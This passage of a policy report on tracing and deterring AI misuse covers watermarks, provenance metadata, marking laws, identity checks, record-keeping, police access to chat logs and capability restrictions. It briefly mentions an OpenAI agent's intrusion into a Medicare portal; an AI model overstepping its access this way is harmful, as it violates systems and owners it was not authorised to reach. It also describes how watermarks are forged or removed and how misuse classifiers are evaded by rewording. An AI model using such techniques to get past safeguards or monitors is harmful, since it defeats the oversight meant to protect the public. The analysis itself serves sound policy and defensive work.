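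Overseeing the developer makes more sense when the developer might be the manipulator. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The company was known, so nobody had to trace an anonymous user. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect such manipulation by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. Such an audit examines how a company runs its model and does not require limiting the model's abilities.

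Distribution usually matters more than who or what wrote the text. Of six Rybar tweets that came from one prompt, the most popular had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers. Suspending the larger account would have reduced the campaign's reach far more than refusing to write the tweets. A platform can suspend an account for being fake without knowing who runs it or proving that anyone believed its posts.

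Platforms can be slow to act, as X was with the Talarico video, and American legislators have limited power to hurry them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have made platforms remove election deepfakes reported by users (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He relied on Section 230, which Meta also invoked in the investors' suit.

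Rules against deceptive conduct are on firmer legal ground than rules against false content, because the government can punish a false caller ID or secret foreign funding regardless of the message. This gives controls on distribution a modest advantage over controls on models, mainly against operators who hide their identity. Neither kind of control does much about an American campaign that publishes a deceptive AI advertisement under its own name. The candidate depicted in the advertisement may have to rely on a defamation suit, which is unlikely to finish before the election.

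## Watermarks and signed metadata: what provenance marks can prove

OpenAI had the prompt behind the Rybar tweets, but outsiders usually have only the finished text. Developers have therefore begun to add evidence of where the output came from to the output. A watermark is a signal hidden in text, pictures or sound that a detector can recognise later. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of how someone made and edited it. Since August 2026, European law has required many AI companies to use marks like these.

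### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then picks one at random, with higher scores making a token more likely. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to bias these picks without the reader noticing:

1. A secret key and the preceding text determine the output of a random number generator.
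2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token using the adjusted scores, and the process repeats with new lists.

The bonus has a substantial effect only when more than one word is likely. If "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "big" is green, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of "big" from 50% to 88%. If the model gives a red word a 99.9% chance, the same bonus lowers that only to 99.3%, even if every alternative is green.

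Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In an unmarked text of T tokens, about γT should be green by chance. If G is the number that actually are, the detector computes

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

where the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies by chance. Suppose γ is 0.25 and a passage of 200 tokens contains 90 green ones. Chance would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.12, so z is 40/6.12, or about 6.5.

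Under the usual bell-curve approximation, an unmarked text would score that high about once in 30 billion tries. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this approximation produces more false positives than expected. For this example, an exact calculation that treats each token as an independent draw gives about one in 1.5 billion, which is still negligible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as a threshold and put its false-positive rate at about 3 in 100,000.

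How much text a detector needs depends on how many choices the model had. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the example, about 75 tokens are enough to reach a z of 4. If only 30% are green, it takes about 1,200 tokens.

Anthropic's Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method chooses between plausible words using a number derived from the key and the preceding words instead of a random one, and doesn't push the model towards particular words. Like the green-list method, it needs choices between words to work, so the mark is faint in short passages, factual statements and code. This limits its use for tracing malicious software.

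### Marks on pictures, sound and files

A watermark changes an image's pixels or a recording's sound too slightly for people to notice. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. OpenAI also uses signed metadata, because the two fail in different ways. Metadata can hold much more information about a file's history, but taking a screenshot or changing the file format can destroy it. A watermark is more likely to survive either one.

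The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the standard's basic unit is a manifest, a set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The program or camera that creates the file also writes the manifest, ties it to the file with a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that names the signer, and recalculate the hash to see whether the file has changed.

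A valid signature is good evidence of who signed the manifest, but it doesn't show that the manifest's statements are true. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged event. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA was never meant to establish authenticity, and that its check for tampering does not cover every part of a file. The signer is usually a company, such as OpenAI or a camera maker, rather than the person who used its product.

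### AI, model or customer

A mark might support the claim that AI made something, that a particular model made it, or that a particular customer made it. Only a claim about the customer helps much in finding a responsible person.

Knowing that AI made something may help a viewer decide whether to believe it, but it does little to help an investigation. Hong Kong police knew that the Arup meeting was fake but still had not publicly named a suspect.

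Knowing which model was used is more useful, but investigators would still need the developer's records to find the account, as they would with AI-written code. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation.

A provider can identify the customer by giving each one a different mark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) develops this approach. The detector then has to try every customer's key, and each additional key is another chance for a false match. With a million customers and a threshold of z = 4, a text that a person wrote unaided would match about 30 keys by chance. A stricter threshold solves this if the text is long enough. For the 200-token passage with 90 green tokens, the chance that any of a million wrong keys would match that well is about 0.07%.

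The other way is to compare the content with the provider's own records. The European Commission's May 2026 study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, treats such logging as one of five methods for marking or detecting AI text. Logging works without a watermark, as the Rybar case showed. But *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that it requires cooperation from the provider, which may be in another country, and fails when someone runs an open-source tool on their own machine.

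Both methods raise the same privacy objection. A mark that can expose scammers can also expose a whistleblower who used a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. Anthropic chose not to identify users in its watermark, which protects the whistleblower but makes the mark much less useful to police.

### When most accusations are false

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false accusations if few of the texts it checks are marked. Suppose a school system or a platform checks a million texts with a detector that catches 90% of the marked ones. The share of accusations that are false depends on the false-positive rate and on how many of the texts are marked.

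| Marked texts in a million | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 900 | 30 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 9 | 30 | 77% |

In the first row, a 1% error rate produces eleven false accusations for every correct one. The second row uses the rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated for z > 4, and shows that this stricter watermark test is much safer. The third row shows that even the strict test is unsafe in a broad search for something very rare. It is more reliable when other evidence has already reduced the number of texts to check.

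A correct flag can also lead to a false accusation. If someone writes a complaint in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, the translation will be watermarked because Claude chose every English word. The mark is accurate, but concluding that Claude invented the complaint would be a mistake. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a detected mark does not conclusively show where content came from.

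### Editing, forgery and outside tests

Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark gradually. If someone puts the 200-token passage into an essay with 800 tokens of their own, about 290 of the 1,000 tokens will be green, and z drops from 6.5 to 2.9. A detector could test each paragraph separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) found that when people had thoroughly paraphrased marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark.

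There is less evidence about the text watermarks now in use. Anthropic says light editing "probably" won't remove Claude's mark completely, but replacing every word will. It gives no detection rates for edits in between.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. In the test, the model wrote a string of digits and then chose one of four words, such as fruit names. If a watermark makes each choice depend on the text just before it, changing the digits should change which word the model tends to choose. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says that model is watermarked.

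A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable, and none in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also showed a shift of about the same size. The best evidence that the test had detected a watermark came later, when Anthropic began marking the two Claude models and one of them then showed a similar shift.

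Outsiders depend on the developer to detect its watermark reliably. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, but not to the general public. Restricting access makes it harder to test which edits defeat the detector, but it may also leave someone accused on the basis of a watermark unable to check the result.

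Forgery is a more serious problem for attribution than editing because it can implicate the wrong party. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović et al., 2024) reported that an attacker with less than $50 could forge or remove marks with an average success rate above 80%. The paper studied green-list watermarks, so the figure may not apply to SynthID-Text. Successfully forging one of today's marks would make a company's model appear to have written text it did not, and if marks identified customers, a forgery could frame a person. C2PA signatures are better protected because forging one normally requires the signer's secret key.

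### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Most people will never run a detector, so a mark on a picture or video matters to them only if the platform turns it into a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether platforms do this in September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks.

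After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. Some of the labels on Instagram and YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. OpenAI had marked its files with both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark, but TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the ones they received. The platforms either missed the marks or did not act on them.

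Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's tools look for survived. This supports OpenAI's reason for using a watermark and metadata together.

The upload test was small, with at most one picture and one video from each tool. It suggests that platforms are improving, since a test by Indicator earlier in 2026 found that Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads, though that test used a different set of tools. Platforms labelled real posts less often than the test uploads. Among posts on subjects such as war and elections that experts judged to be deepfakes, platforms had labelled only 33%, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The experts judged by eye, so they will have made some mistakes.

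### What a missing mark proves

A missing mark proves very little, partly because of open-weight models. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can watermark everything the model writes. With an open-weight model, each user controls the software that picks the tokens, so each user decides whether to add a watermark. Researchers have tried training the watermark into the model, but users can retrain the model, which may remove it.

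People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to choose an unmarked model, and open-weight models like those reportedly used in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi give them that choice. As more mainstream services add marks, detectors may mostly flag content from people who had no reason to hide their use of AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator thinks there is an even chance that AI wrote a text, and the detector finds no mark. If 60% of all AI text carries a detectable mark, the chance that AI wrote this one falls to 29%. But if the investigator is dealing with a deliberate deceiver, and only 5% of AI text from deceivers carries a detectable mark, the chance falls only to 49%.

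OpenAI's verification tool gives no definite answer when it finds no mark. People may still take a missing mark as a sign that content is authentic. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research showing that labels on some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

### Marking laws in the EU, California and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must tell people that AI made it, and a similar duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text* explains that a hidden mark from the provider does not satisfy the deployer's duty. The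 provider's duty resembles a capability-based rule, because it applies to any system that can generate content, whoever uses it. The deployer's duty is use-based and exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who probably post many of the deepfakes on social media.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting them. Anthropic has signed it and marks text worldwide, because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. OpenAI began extending its marks to text in the EU in October. Providers that breach either duty risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). As of early December, no regulator appears to have announced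 such a fine, but the transition period has only just ended.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. At first it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September, removed that threshold and took effect immediately. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state, with a few exemptions.

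Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that gives their name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier for the content. They must also offer a free tool for checking it. A provider that had kept the right records could use the identifier to find the account behind a fake video.

From January 2027, large platforms in California must detect provenance data and show it to users. Websites that host downloadable models must also stop knowingly offering any that don't add the required disclosures, as O'Melveny notes. The second rule is aimed at open-weight models, though it can't reach copies people already have. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue, and they do not appear to have brought a case yet.

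China started earlier and has enforced its rules far more. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* reports that four Chinese agencies jointly required labels on all AI-generated content online from 1 September 2025. The rules apply to AI services, platforms that distribute content and users who post it. Regulators issued warnings and removed apps from app stores that November. By February 2026 they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In April they penalised those responsible for three ByteDance services, including the video editor Jianying, for poor labelling, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for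 Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a larger round of account removals.

These figures show that a government with close control over platforms can punish missing labels on a large scale. They don't reveal how much unlabelled content regulators missed, or whether anyone responsible for a harm faced consequences beyond losing an account. The Chinese rules also link content to customers. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the AI service may provide it but must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

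## Identity checks and records kept by AI and computing providers

Under the Chinese rule on unlabelled content, an AI service can still produce the same material as before, but the record of who received it gives investigators a starting point if someone misuses it. Some American AI companies now similarly run know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity before or during service, and keep records of what each customer does. These are upstream controls because the supplier applies them, but the model remains just as capable for anyone willing to be identified.

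### From an identity check to a police referral

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes how the parts could fit together. Redwood, a non-profit AI safety organisation, assumes that developers cannot reliably stop people from tricking a model into answering dangerous questions. It proposes removing advanced biology from the main model and offering it through a separate service:

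1. A customer submits a passport or similar document to get access.
2. Several AI classifiers check every query and answer for signs of bioterrorism.
3. Human experts read the most suspicious ones.
4. If they find evidence of a plot, the company bans the customer and refers the case to the FBI.

Investigators could then use a warrant to get the rest of the customer's records.

Even weak classifiers can catch an attacker who needs many answers. In Redwood's example, an attacker needs 100 answers and the classifiers catch each dangerous query only 5% of the time. The chance that all 100 queries escape detection is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company would catch the attacker about 99.4% of the time. This assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. An attacker who found a wording that consistently evaded the classifiers would be much less likely to be caught.

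The identity check matters because a ban does little if the customer can open another account. Someone who spread the 100 queries over 20 anonymous accounts would have a 23% chance of losing any given account, and could replace any they lost.

Innocent users would also lose some privacy in Redwood's example. If experts read 0.1% of harmless queries, a biologist who sends 100 of them has roughly a 10% chance that a stranger will read at least one.

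Hacking is harder to separate from a model's ordinary abilities, and Redwood expected the main model to be capable of it. But Redwood thought a developer could tolerate more failures with hacking, because a biological attack might need only hundreds of answers, while hackers would need perhaps 100,000 to do $100 million of damage.

### Who has to prove their identity

OpenAI has reserved some of its models' hacking abilities for verified users. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it later added tiers for people who could authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, the programme is now called Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red.

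Individuals must pass a government ID check to get OpenAI's trusted cyber access. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one can still use ChatGPT but lose this access. Organisations fill in a form about their intended use and make formal attestations to OpenAI.

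Outside that programme, OpenAI began requiring organisations in April 2025 to verify their identity before using its latest models through its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to the models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected that developers would need a government photo ID and proof that they belonged to the organisation.

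Anthropic checks identity in "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities", which it does not list, or during a routine check. Individuals must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number.

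Anthropic's 2024 safety policy allowed weaker safeguards for "trusted users" of its most dangerous models, including those that might help with biological weapons. The company first had to show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and log retention, would protect the public equally well. Google gives business customers tools to control how their staff use Gemini, so employers do some of the checking.

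### What companies keep and what police can get

A verified name is useful to investigators only if the company still has a record of what that person did. In 2025 OpenAI kept its API's abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic kept classifier-flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, or for up to three years if its reviewers had read them.

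Under policies like Anthropic's, the classifier affects both which evidence is kept and whom the company investigates. If it misses a scammer's prompts, they may be deleted before a victim complains.

OpenAI (2025) requires American police to present at least a subpoena for account details such as a name, email address or payment information, and a warrant or its equivalent for the conversations themselves. Google also asks for a warrant before giving American authorities the content of a user's messages. A subpoena is easier to get, because police do not have to convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime.

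Police still make these requests rarely. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, excluding those made under national security powers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by spring 2026.

### Chatbot records in criminal cases

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data came from a case in Maine, *U.S. v. Hoehner*. The suspected administrator of a child abuse website told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts. One prompt, according to Heise's *Precedent*, was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Homeland Security investigators used these harmless prompts to ask OpenAI for the user's name, address, payment details and other conversations.

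OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, but Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that investigators identified the suspect from personal details he had shared himself. The case shows how investigators could use a prompt to identify someone, but it is not an example of them solving a crime that way.

In the other known cases, police usually had a suspect before they obtained the chat records. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) points out that the FBI already knew whose account it wanted when it used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Florida prosecutors have charged Hisham Abugharbieh with two murders. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about putting a human in a garbage bag and throwing it in a dumpster, then asked "How would they find out". ABC 17 News also reports that investigators used a ChatGPT conversation in the Los Angeles wildfire arson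 case, and that a conversation with Snapchat's AI was important evidence in a 2024 murder trial in Virginia.

The Washington Post found only 12 public court cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations, according to TechSpot. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence from investigations never becomes public. Police can also find conversations on a suspect's phone without asking the AI company for them.

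These records are good evidence of what a suspect intended, which helps with the last step of attribution, bringing the person to account. The cases contain much less evidence that the records help police find an unknown offender. That matters for fraud and hacking, where investigators often have an account or server but no name.

### The warning OpenAI did not pass on

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated system had flagged the account for human review. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

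*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, criticises OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar to the police before the attack. It quotes the company's policy, which required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for such a report. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. When the police released Van Rootselaar's name, the company discovered that she had got around its ban with a second account.

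O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, described the company's changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers no longer expect a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct point of contact and to improve its detection of banned users who return. It would have referred the June account under the new criteria. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. DW reported that the premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

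Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The ban didn't prevent it, and may have kept OpenAI from seeing what the user did next, since the company didn't notice the user's second account. An ID check on new accounts would have made that account harder to open.

Lowering the threshold for reporting users to police also has drawbacks. OpenAI had argued that too many referrals could distress young people when officers turned up unannounced. If the company wrongly reported one in 100,000 of its 900 million users, police would have 9,000 false leads to follow up.

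After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to police, according to eWeek's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June 2026, after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions. OpenAI said it had cooperated with police in both cases, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Lawsuits like this give companies a reason to report more, but could also discourage them from monitoring conversations if the ones they flag become the best evidence against them.

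### Customer checks for rented computing

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no prompts with its developer but may still rent the computer it runs on. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report any transaction they knew could help a foreigner train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware that something was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out.

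In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition asked that cloud companies be able to rely on what customers certify about their own models. The request has some merit because a cloud company often cannot see what its customers are computing, but a dishonest customer would sign a false certification. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the know-your-customer rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalised it since.

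The government has gone further in requiring customer checks for exports of advanced chips. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter seeking a licence to sell certain chips to China must show that the buyer will screen its remote users, so the rule relies on the Chinese buyer to run the checks.

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that providing cloud computing was not subject to export rules. On 19 November, the bureau narrowed that exemption with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing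 power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Suppliers must therefore investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations), or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the training threshold in the EU's AI Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that share work over a network count as one, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on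 such customers after buying the chips.

The rule will do little to trace ordinary misuse, because it covers where a customer's owners are based and investigators need to know who rented a particular machine on a particular day. A hacker running an agent on a handful of chips is also far below the threshold. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have been more useful for tracing such a hacker, at least one who was foreign and used an American cloud company.

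Ownership can be hard to establish even for very large customers. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, to past Chinese state investment through a complex network of companies. A supplier could presumably have searched the same records. But past investment does not prove present control, and the supplier would have had to decide how much suspicion justified refusing a large order.

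### How offenders avoid identification

A hardware passkey makes it much harder for hackers to steal a verified account remotely, but the owner can still lend or rent out the account, as money mules do with bank accounts.

Even honest resellers make users harder to trace. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted that OpenAI's API check verified organisations, not individual users. If a scammer uses a writing app built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI may know only who made the app. Police would then have to ask that company, which may have collected only an email address from its customers.

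An American warrant also has limited force against a foreign provider with no business in the United States. Redwood says its scheme would not help with open-weight models. The checks therefore work best for crimes that depend on a hosted model and could not be committed with an open-weight one.

Identity checks and records may raise q, the chance of being held responsible, only slightly even when they work. If verified accounts raised the success rate of tracing from 40% to 80% and that of identification from 50% to 90% in the earlier invented example, q would rise only from 2% to about 7%. Half of the harms would still go unnoticed, and four in five of the people identified would still avoid being held responsible, often because they lived in countries that would not extradite them.

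### Privacy, warrants and retention limits

Identity checks end the pseudonymous access that many people have had to chatbots. That may matter little to a security researcher, but a lot to someone asking about an illness, an abusive partner or a government they fear. TechSpot notes that these conversations generally lack the legal confidentiality of talking to a doctor or lawyer. The best response is to require checks only for dangerous functions, as OpenAI does with its cyber programme, though this gets harder as ordinary models become more capable.

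The identity documents are also a target for thieves. Anthropic uses a contractor, Persona, to collect and hold the ID images, and says it doesn't copy them to its own systems or use identity data for training. Using a contractor keeps the images separate from users' conversations, which limits what a thief could learn from one break-in. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also covers templates of users' facial geometry. People cannot change their faces after a leak, and Anthropic's help page does not specify how long Persona keeps the data.

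Reverse warrants raise a different objection. Police use an ordinary warrant to look for evidence about a suspect, but they use a reverse warrant to find suspects by asking a company for everyone who did something, such as searching for a certain phrase. Stanford CIS (2025) argues that reverse warrants are inherently overbroad under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The Maine warrant looked more acceptable because police sought one particular ChatGPT user. A demand for everyone who had asked about a certain poison would include novelists, nurses and worried parents with innocent reasons for asking.

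A warrant requirement protects users only from the police. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* describes a court order requiring OpenAI to turn over the logs in a copyright case. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, but people often reveal who they are in what they write.

Deleting records early protects users from all these risks, since nobody can steal or demand a log that no longer exists, but it also destroys evidence. Logs kept for only 30 days might have been deleted before OpenAI found its own agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. American law lets police order a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. This helps only if police identify the provider before the records are deleted.

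## Restricting capabilities upstream: when it is justified and how it fails

Identity checks and stored records help only if somebody later uses them to find an offender. A supplier can instead withhold a dangerous capability so that fewer people can cause harm, but honest users then lose it too.

Most restrictions on AI models risk cutting off people they are not aimed at, failing to bind foreign competitors, or both. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security and cybersecurity, required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, including people the order did not target. The order also did not bind Moonshot AI, a competitor in Beijing. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Moonshot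 released its Kimi K3 model a few weeks later and then published the weights.

### Where misuse can be stopped

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain with three stages. An offender acquires the necessary abilities, uses them to cause harm, and then may face consequences. For a pornographic deepfake, a developer could stop its model from making sexual images, a social network could find and remove the picture, or a court could punish whoever made it.

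Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene at the two later stages where possible, because more is known by then. A developer often can't tell whether a question about how to break into a network comes from a criminal or a security tester. Once someone has broken in, there is much less doubt about their intent. But punishing people requires attribution, so if attribution usually fails, more of the intervention has to happen earlier.

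Their idea of acting on capabilities includes filters, customer checks, limits on chips, and controls on things other than AI that an offender needs. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the journal version, adds DNA synthesis screening as an example. The idea also includes watermarks and logs, which make misuse easier to trace without changing what a model can do. Weak attribution is therefore a reason to consider better tracing before taking abilities away.

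### Comparing harm prevented with use lost

Anderljung and Hazell judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value of the use lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it.

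Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a model's hacking abilities a million times a year for legitimate work worth $20 each time, and 1,000 times for misuse that does $5,000 of harm each time. The Value Ratio is $5 million divided by $20 million, or 0.25. The developer adds a filter that blocks 60% of the misuses and 5% of the legitimate uses. Honest users lose the full value of a blocked request, while half of the blocked offenders succeed anyway by rewording the request or using another model. The Targetedness Ratio is therefore (0.60 ÷ 0.05) × (0.5 ÷ 1) = 6, and the product of the two ratios is 1.5.

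| Restriction | Blocked offenders who succeed anyway | Harm prevented | Use lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 50% | $1.5 million | $1 million | 1.5 |
| Filter, with a good substitute available | 90% | $0.3 million | $1 million | 0.3 |
| Removing the abilities | 50% | $2.5 million | $20 million | 0.125 |
| Removing the abilities, when one misuse would do $1 billion of harm | 90% | $100 million | $20 million | 5 |

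The filter is worthwhile only if it permanently stops at least a third of the offenders it blocks. A good substitute can therefore turn a sensible restriction into a wasteful one. (Honest users can also switch, which reduces the cost, but a hospital or bank may need months to approve a new supplier.)

The last row shows why the size of the harm matters so much. Removing the abilities is the bluntest option, and nine in ten offenders get around it, but it is still worthwhile if it has a one in ten chance of preventing a billion-dollar disaster. Those odds are optimistic, because the most dangerous offender may also be the most determined to find a substitute.

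Nobody has reliable figures to put into these ratios, since even the number of AI-assisted frauds is unknown. In a summary of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, offer three conditions instead. Restrictions on capabilities are most warranted when "some or all" of these hold:

- The harm from misuse is especially large.
- Other ways of reducing the misuse do not work well enough alone.
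- It is possible to restrict access without affecting many legitimate users.

Weak attribution helps satisfy only the second condition, and it may not be enough even for that. For example, police rarely catch scammers, but a bank can still stop a payment. "Some or all" is also too lenient, because a restriction could meet one condition and still do more harm than good, as the filter in the second row does.

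One of their case studies shows how hard the conditions are to apply. In 2021 two researchers modified MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity instead. This took little more than swapping a 1 and a 0. Within hours, the program, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed over 40,000 toxins, including some it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

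Anderljung and Hazell would offer programs like MegaSyn only as online services that filter the results and record who requested them. The harm is severe enough to justify this, and few chemists need a list of new nerve agents. But its developers built MegaSyn from public data and software, so others could build something similar. Anderljung and Hazell accept that controls on ingredients and on chemical manufacturers are probably more important.

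### Developers as gatekeepers

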